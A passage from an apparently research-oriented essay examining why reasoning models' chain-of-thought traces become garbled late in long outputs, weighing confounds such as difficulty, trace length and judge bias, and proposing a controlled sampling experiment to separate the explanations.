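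Serval tested persistence more directly. At about step 100 of the ledger task, the experiment added 10 to the counter in the model's last line. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number and never corrected it. When each later message included the true count, all 20 runs returned to it within two steps. Serval's results don't show whether a single reminder would be enough. A garbled passage might persist in the same way until something outside it, such as the marker before the answer, indicates what kind of text comes next.

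Attention patterns may also make it harder for a model to recover from garbled text. *Reasoning Fails Where Step Flow Breaks* (2026) compares correct and incorrect traces for the same prompts and estimates how much each step depends on earlier ones. In the model's early layers, correct traces visibly depend on the question, while incorrect ones depend mainly on the current step and its neighbours. If that nearby text were garbled, the model would have little else to help it recover. But the comparison doesn't establish whether losing the link to the question causes the errors or results from them.

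### Hard questions and long traces

As with QwQ's scores, a plot of illegibility against position can rise just because only long traces reach the later positions. Suppose 80 traces on easy questions are 4,000 tokens long and 1% garbled throughout, while 20 traces on hard questions are 20,000 tokens long and 10% garbled throughout. The average is 2.8% over the first 4,000 tokens and 10% after that, where only the long traces remain, even though no trace gets worse as it goes on.

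Hard questions could make garbling more likely from the first token onward, because a more uncertain model gives its top token less probability and leaves more for the others. The same uncertainty leads to more wrong answers and usually to longer traces. Length, errors and illegibility would then rise together without any of them causing the others.

Garbled text can also make a trace longer. The garbled passage itself adds tokens, and the model may need more to get back to the problem. Comparing long traces with short ones can't show whether the length or the garbling came first.

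Pooling traces from different questions can also hide a real rise in the hazard. Suppose that half of all traces have zero hazard and the other half have a constant hazard of 0.0001 per token. The average hazard among traces that are still legible starts at 0.00005. By token 20,000, most of the vulnerable traces have already produced illegible text, and the average is down to about 0.00001. The hazard seems to fall by about three-quarters, although it is constant for every trace.

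Trace length follows difficulty more closely on some tasks than on others. Marjanović and colleagues asked R1 to label sentences as positive or negative after showing it examples, some of them deliberately mislabelled. As the mislabelled share rose from 0% to 75%, the average trace grew from about 410 to 2,410 tokens and accuracy fell from 98% to 30%. When every example was mislabelled, accuracy fell further, to 6%, but the traces shrank to about 1,180 tokens; contradictory examples gave R1 much more to reason about than consistently wrong ones.

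Dai, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *ELAIPBENCH*, found that models wrote traces of similar length for easy, moderate and hard questions in a set of 403 about AI research papers. R1's accuracy, however, fell from 61% on easy questions to 46% on moderate ones and 1% on hard ones. Controlling for length therefore doesn't necessarily control for difficulty, or the other way round.

GPT-4o, the judge, gives hesitant text higher illegibility scores, so a change in hesitation along the trace would look like a change in legibility. *AbductionBench* (2026) measures several features by relative position in the reasoning of eight models, on tasks of finding the best explanation for some evidence. Uncertainty and backtracking peaked near the middle, and the models tended to commit to an answer in the last fifth. A judge that penalises hesitation would therefore rate the middle of a trace as the least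 legible part.

Traces that end in wrong answers may be different, with hesitation growing as they go on. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues, 2026) presents an error detector that uses growing hesitation and increasingly uneven step lengths as warning signs. It competed well with more complex detectors on benchmarks that included GPQA Diamond. Because the detector combines many signs, its success doesn't prove that hesitation grows in most wrong traces. If hesitation does grow, a judge could report that legibility declines late in traces on hard questions even when no text is garbled.

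### What studies of length and accuracy add

Accuracy is much easier to measure than legibility, and several studies have examined how it changes with length. Marjanović and colleagues sampled 50 traces from R1 for each of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME and sorted each problem's traces into five groups by length. On several problems, accuracy rose with length, peaked in a middle group and then fell. The same pattern held when they combined all 30 problems after rescaling the lengths within each one. Since each trace is compared only with others on the same problem, differences in difficulty between problems can't explain the pattern.

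Multiplication gave a similar result. R1 always succeeded with numbers of up to six digits and almost always failed with numbers of more than twelve, however long it reasoned. For numbers in between, it was most accurate when its reasoning was of medium length. Marjanović and colleagues suggest two reasons why accuracy falls when the reasoning is very long. R1 may follow a wrong approach until it gives up, or it may find the right answer, wrongly reject it and settle on another. A reader could follow the text in either case, so a drop in accuracy doesn't imply that the text is less legible.

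R1 also produced these long traces without being forced to continue, presumably often because something had already gone wrong. When a model is forced to continue, its trace can be long without anything having gone wrong first. In *Thinking Long, but Short*, Metel, Cui and colleagues (2026) did this with R1's distilled models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, replacing the end marker with "Wait" each time a model produced it. A few extra rounds of reasoning can help, but with too many, accuracy fell and the output became repetitive.

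Metel and colleagues believe that attention breaks down when the context fills with contradictory and repetitive passages. Their method keeps only the prompt, the first round of reasoning and the shortest later round in context while the model writes the next one. Accuracy then stayed higher and more stable over a wide range of rounds, so the number of rounds can't be the whole cause of the decline, and what remains in the context must matter. But the method also selects short rounds and renumbers the positions of the remaining tokens, so the result doesn't show which change helped. The instability they describe is repetition in small models prone to loops, and they offer no evidence that longer reasoning produces garbled text.

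*Early Stopping for Large Reasoning Models via Confidence Dynamics* (2026) also links long traces with repetition. It compares the 50 AIME traces that score highest on a measure of degeneration with the 50 that score lowest. The high-scoring traces were longer and less accurate, repeated more phrases and switched between answers far more often. Harder problems could explain much of this difference, because the two groups weren't matched by problem.

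Wrong traces can be shorter than correct ones, so length is not a reliable sign of trouble. *The Tell-Tale Trace* (2026) compared traces on 105 logic problems that Llama3-8B got wrong and Qwen3-14B got right, and the wrong traces were about half as long. They also settled into repeated checking and began to wrap up earlier, at 77% of their length instead of 90%. The difference in length appeared only between model families, while the extra repetition also appeared within a family.

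### A test that could separate the explanations

The test requires running a model with public weights, such as R1 or QwQ, on a server whose output matches that of a trusted copy. The researcher would sample perhaps 20 traces for each of 100 GPQA questions at temperatures of 0.6, 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2, record the top-p and top-k settings, and keep everything else fixed.

The researcher would then split each trace into windows of, say, 500 tokens. Fixed windows are better here than tenths of a trace, because a tenth covers 400 tokens in a short trace and 2,000 in a long one. Judges would label the windows in random order, using the same categories and background information as in the reading study suggested for QwQ, and bilingual readers would check a sample. The first garbled window in each trace would mark the onset. The researcher would then calculate the hazard at each position from the traces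 that are still clean at that point, comparing traces only with others on the same question.

The last condition matters because a measure pooled across problems mixes differences between good and bad traces with differences between easy and hard problems, as Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*. Their method, which also suggests the next step, was to cut traces after 75% of their length and have the model write the rest again. On a set of difficult science problems, GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, returned to its original answer 66% of the time when that answer was correct and 22% when it was wrong. Evidently, the last quarter of a trace can turn out very differently even when the beginning is the same.

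To test for an effect of length, the researcher would cut clean traces after 2,000, 8,000 and 16,000 tokens and sample many 1,000-token continuations from each point at every temperature. Using only traces long enough for all three cuts would keep the questions the same at each depth. Adding irrelevant text to the prompt for some of the short prefixes would show whether context length matters apart from progress through the problem.

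| Explanation | Garbled text in continuations of clean prefixes | Effect of a lower temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Constant risk from sampling | Equally common at every depth | Falls steeply |
| Damage from context length | More common at greater depth and with added text | May persist |
| Serving fault | Appears only on the faulty server | Depends on the fault |
| Odd language from training | Appears on a trusted server, with the same words recurring | Mostly persists |
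| Repetition loops | None, but readable text repeats | Loops become more common |
| A judge that penalises Chinese or hesitation | None, but illegibility scores are high | Little change |

If the late decline comes only from mixing easy and hard questions, it should disappear when the researcher compares traces on the same question.

A further comparison would test whether garbled tokens lead to more garbled tokens. The researcher would cut a trace shortly after garbling begins and sample continuations from two versions, one unchanged and one with the garbled tokens replaced by readable text of the same length. The unchanged version should produce much more garbled text if the earlier garbled tokens are the cause, and about the same amount if the cause is the length of the context.

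The test would need many samples, because garbling may be rare. With $h$ at 0.00002, about 2% of 1,000-token continuations would become garbled. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 4%, the researcher would need about 1,140 continuations at each depth, or 12 for each of 100 questions, and more if results for the same question tend to agree. A higher temperature would produce more garbled cases, so comparing depths would take fewer continuations.

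A smaller study could begin with the R1 traces in Jose's public repository. Grading windows of these traces in shuffled order would show where Targon's garbled passages began, how long they lasted and whether they gathered near the end, which is so far only an impression. The study couldn't identify the cause, because nobody can send new requests to Targon's server.
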